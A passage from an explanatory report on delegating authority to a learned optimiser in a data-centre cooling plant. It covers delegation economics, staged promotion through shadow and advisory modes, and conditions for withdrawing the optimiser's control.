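If the supplier only gives advice, it has a reason to exaggerate, and the owner knows this. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that only vague messages are then believable. With b = 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two messages, "low" and "high", with a border at some point x. The owner responds to "low" with the middle of the lower range, x/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. At the border, the supplier must be indifferent between the two responses, so the setting it wants, x + b, must lie halfway between them:

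x + b = (1 + 2x) / 4, so x = 0.5 − 2b

For b = 0.1 the border is at 0.3, or 8 °C, and the owner sets the water to either 6.5 or 11.5 °C. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. For b = 0.3 the border would be at −0.1, which is outside the range, so no message is believable and the advice is worthless.

If the supplier has full authority, it always chooses the best setting plus b, so the loss is always b².

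Capped authority lets the supplier choose any setting up to a cap, c. When the best setting is below c − b, the supplier gets the setting it wants, and the owner loses b². Above that point the supplier chooses c, and the owner loses the square of the distance between c and the best setting. Averaging over all the possibilities gives

loss = b² × (c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This is zero when 1 − c = b, so the best cap is c = 1 − b. Putting that back into the formula gives

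loss = b² × (1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² × (1 − 4b/3)

*Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) gives the same result for biases below one half. The cap of 1 − b takes effect whenever the best setting lies between 1 − 2b and 1. It is the midpoint of that range, which is what the owner would choose knowing only that the best setting was somewhere in it.

| Arrangement | Average loss, b = 0.1 | Average loss, b = 0.3 |
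|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Strategic advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Full authority | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Authority capped at 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With the small bias, giving the supplier authority helps a great deal, and capping it at 14 °C adds only a little. With the large bias, full authority is worse than ignoring the supplier, but authority capped at 12 °C is clearly the best of the four arrangements. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) concludes more generally that handing over control beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the owner's uncertainty. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single permitted range is the best form of delegation when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

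Dessein finds that an owner who delegates a decision to an adviser is usually worse off keeping a veto, unless their interests are in extreme conflict. This is probably because an adviser who could be vetoed proposes what the owner will accept, so the owner benefits less from the adviser's knowledge. A plant's owner still needs a stop button in case the service malfunctions.

Arve and Honryo consider an adviser who can prove what the best setting is and then bargain over the decision. If the two sides have equal weight in the bargaining and b = 0.3, they settle on the best setting plus 0.15, and the loss is only 0.0225. So verifiable evidence can be better for the owner than a cap, if the owner has time to examine it. But the two do not combine well, because the supplier will produce its evidence and bargain whenever that would bring the setting closer to the one it wants than the cap would.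 In the model, this leaves no useful range of settings to delegate. A plant that relies on a cap should therefore avoid renegotiating it case by case.

#### Where an ordinary optimiser differs

The model assumes an adviser who anticipates how the owner will use its advice and adjusts the advice accordingly. An ordinary optimiser doesn't do this, so if it always suggests water 1 °C too warm, the owner can subtract 1 °C from every suggestion and reduce the loss to zero. A strategic supplier would respond by adding another degree.

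As with clipped suggestions, the plant must record each result under the setting it actually ran. Otherwise, when the optimiser suggests 11 °C and the plant runs 10 °C, the optimiser will learn that "11 °C" saves less than expected and "12 °C" saves more. It will then start suggesting 12 °C, cancelling the plant's correction without acting strategically.

The owner rarely knows the bias, which may change with the weather or a software update. Correcting the objective is a better remedy when possible, for example by adding the cost of water to a score that counts only electricity. The strategic model describes the supplier better than it describes the software, because a company paid by results can choose the objective, the updates and what to tell the customer.

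The model also treats water that is 1 °C too warm as being as bad as water that is 1 °C too cold. In a real hall, water that is too cold wastes some electricity, but water that is too warm may damage computers. The formula for the cap is therefore designed for good settings on average, and a safety limit may need to be much lower.

### Promotion in stages

The objections to the first two premises suggest giving an optimiser authority in stages, each of which supplies evidence that the previous one could not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a typical path that starts with offline tests and simulation, then moves to shadow mode and a limited live trial. Full use comes only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the return to the old controller. Naug and colleagues add a trial on a small physical test rig before shadow mode, and they would begin live control under supervision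 on a non-critical part of the plant.

For the cooling plant, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What can take effect | What the owner can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing in the real plant | Whether the service makes gross errors |
| Shadow mode | Nothing | Whether it copes with live data, and how many suggestions the request check would refuse |
| Advisory mode | Suggestions that the operator accepts | How the plant responds to those suggestions |
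| Narrow direct control | Water from 8 to 10 °C, with an operator present | What happens when every permitted suggestion takes effect |
| Wider direct control | Water from 7 to 12 °C, at any hour | How the service performs at night and in unusual weather |

Each stage should end when the service has met stated conditions, not on a fixed date. Three months without problems from October to December give little evidence of how the service will perform in a heatwave. The owner can also give the service authority over some decisions and not others, such as letting it set the water temperature while an operator still decides how many chillers to run.

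A trial on part of a plant can make a controller look better than it is. Suppose a service controls four of a hall's ten cooling units and runs them too gently. The other six, under their ordinary controllers, will work harder and keep the air cool, so the four units appear to save electricity without warming the hall. Once the service controls all ten, no other units can make up for its mistakes. During the trial, the owner should measure the whole hall's energy use and check whether the other units are working harder than usual.

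An owner can also increase an optimiser's authority by letting it act more often. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes software that chooses at each step between a learned controller and a trusted fallback. It has a series of modes, each relying more on the learned controller than the last. In the "Balanced" mode, under simplified assumptions, the learned controller is expected to act at least as often as the fallback. If the learned controller is bad at keeping the system stable, the more permissive modes may leave the fallback too few steps to reach the goal. This happens from the "Moderate" mode onward, so an owner could find the mode at which performance starts to fall and use a less permissive one.

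A promotion should apply to a particular version of the software. After an update, the optimiser is partly new, and its record comes from the previous version. Repeating every stage after a minor correction would be excessive, but a few days in shadow mode would at least show whether the new version's suggestions differ from the old one's.

### When to withdraw authority

The owner should write down the conditions for withdrawal before promoting the service. Once the savings are in next year's budget, there will be pressure to explain away a bad week. For the cooling plant, reasonable conditions include:

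- the hall exceeds 26 °C, or a sensor that the service depends on fails;
- the request check refuses several suggestions in a row;
- the weather or the computers' workload moves outside the range that the trials covered;
- someone changes the equipment, the objective or the software;
- the saving over advisory mode disappears;
- nobody on site can run the plant without the service.

The first three call for an automatic handover because waiting for a meeting could take too long. The others allow time for a person to decide.

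Some services can detect unfamiliar conditions from their own uncertainty. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests this for an electricity network, where a learned controller hands over to a conventional optimisation program when its uncertainty is high. At one setting, fallback use was 61.5 per cent, and the handovers removed 88.0 per cent of the gap in constraint cost, a measure of how badly the controller breaks the network's limits. The uncertainty estimate therefore picked out many of the risky situations. But a controller that hands over that often in difficult conditions delivers much less of its promised saving there, and the owner should include this when judging whether promotion is worthwhile. A plant should not rely on uncertainty alone, because a service can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

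An operator can withdraw some of an optimiser's authority and leave the rest. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes safeguards for a forthcoming health trial in which software decides when to send people messages encouraging exercise. If a weekly update fails its checks, the software keeps the most recent component that passed. The operator of a cooling plant could similarly return to the previous version of the optimiser after a faulty update. The operator could also narrow the permitted range from 7–12 °C to 8–10 °C, or move the service back to advisory mode while engineers investigate.

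Restoring the service's authority should take more than removing it, and a person should first find out what went wrong. If the service regained control as soon as the hall fell below 26 °C, the same mistake could warm the hall again within minutes, and the plant would switch back and forth all afternoon. If a sensor failed, replacing it may be enough. If the service misjudged how the hall would respond, it should go back to shadow mode, because its earlier record is no longer good evidence.
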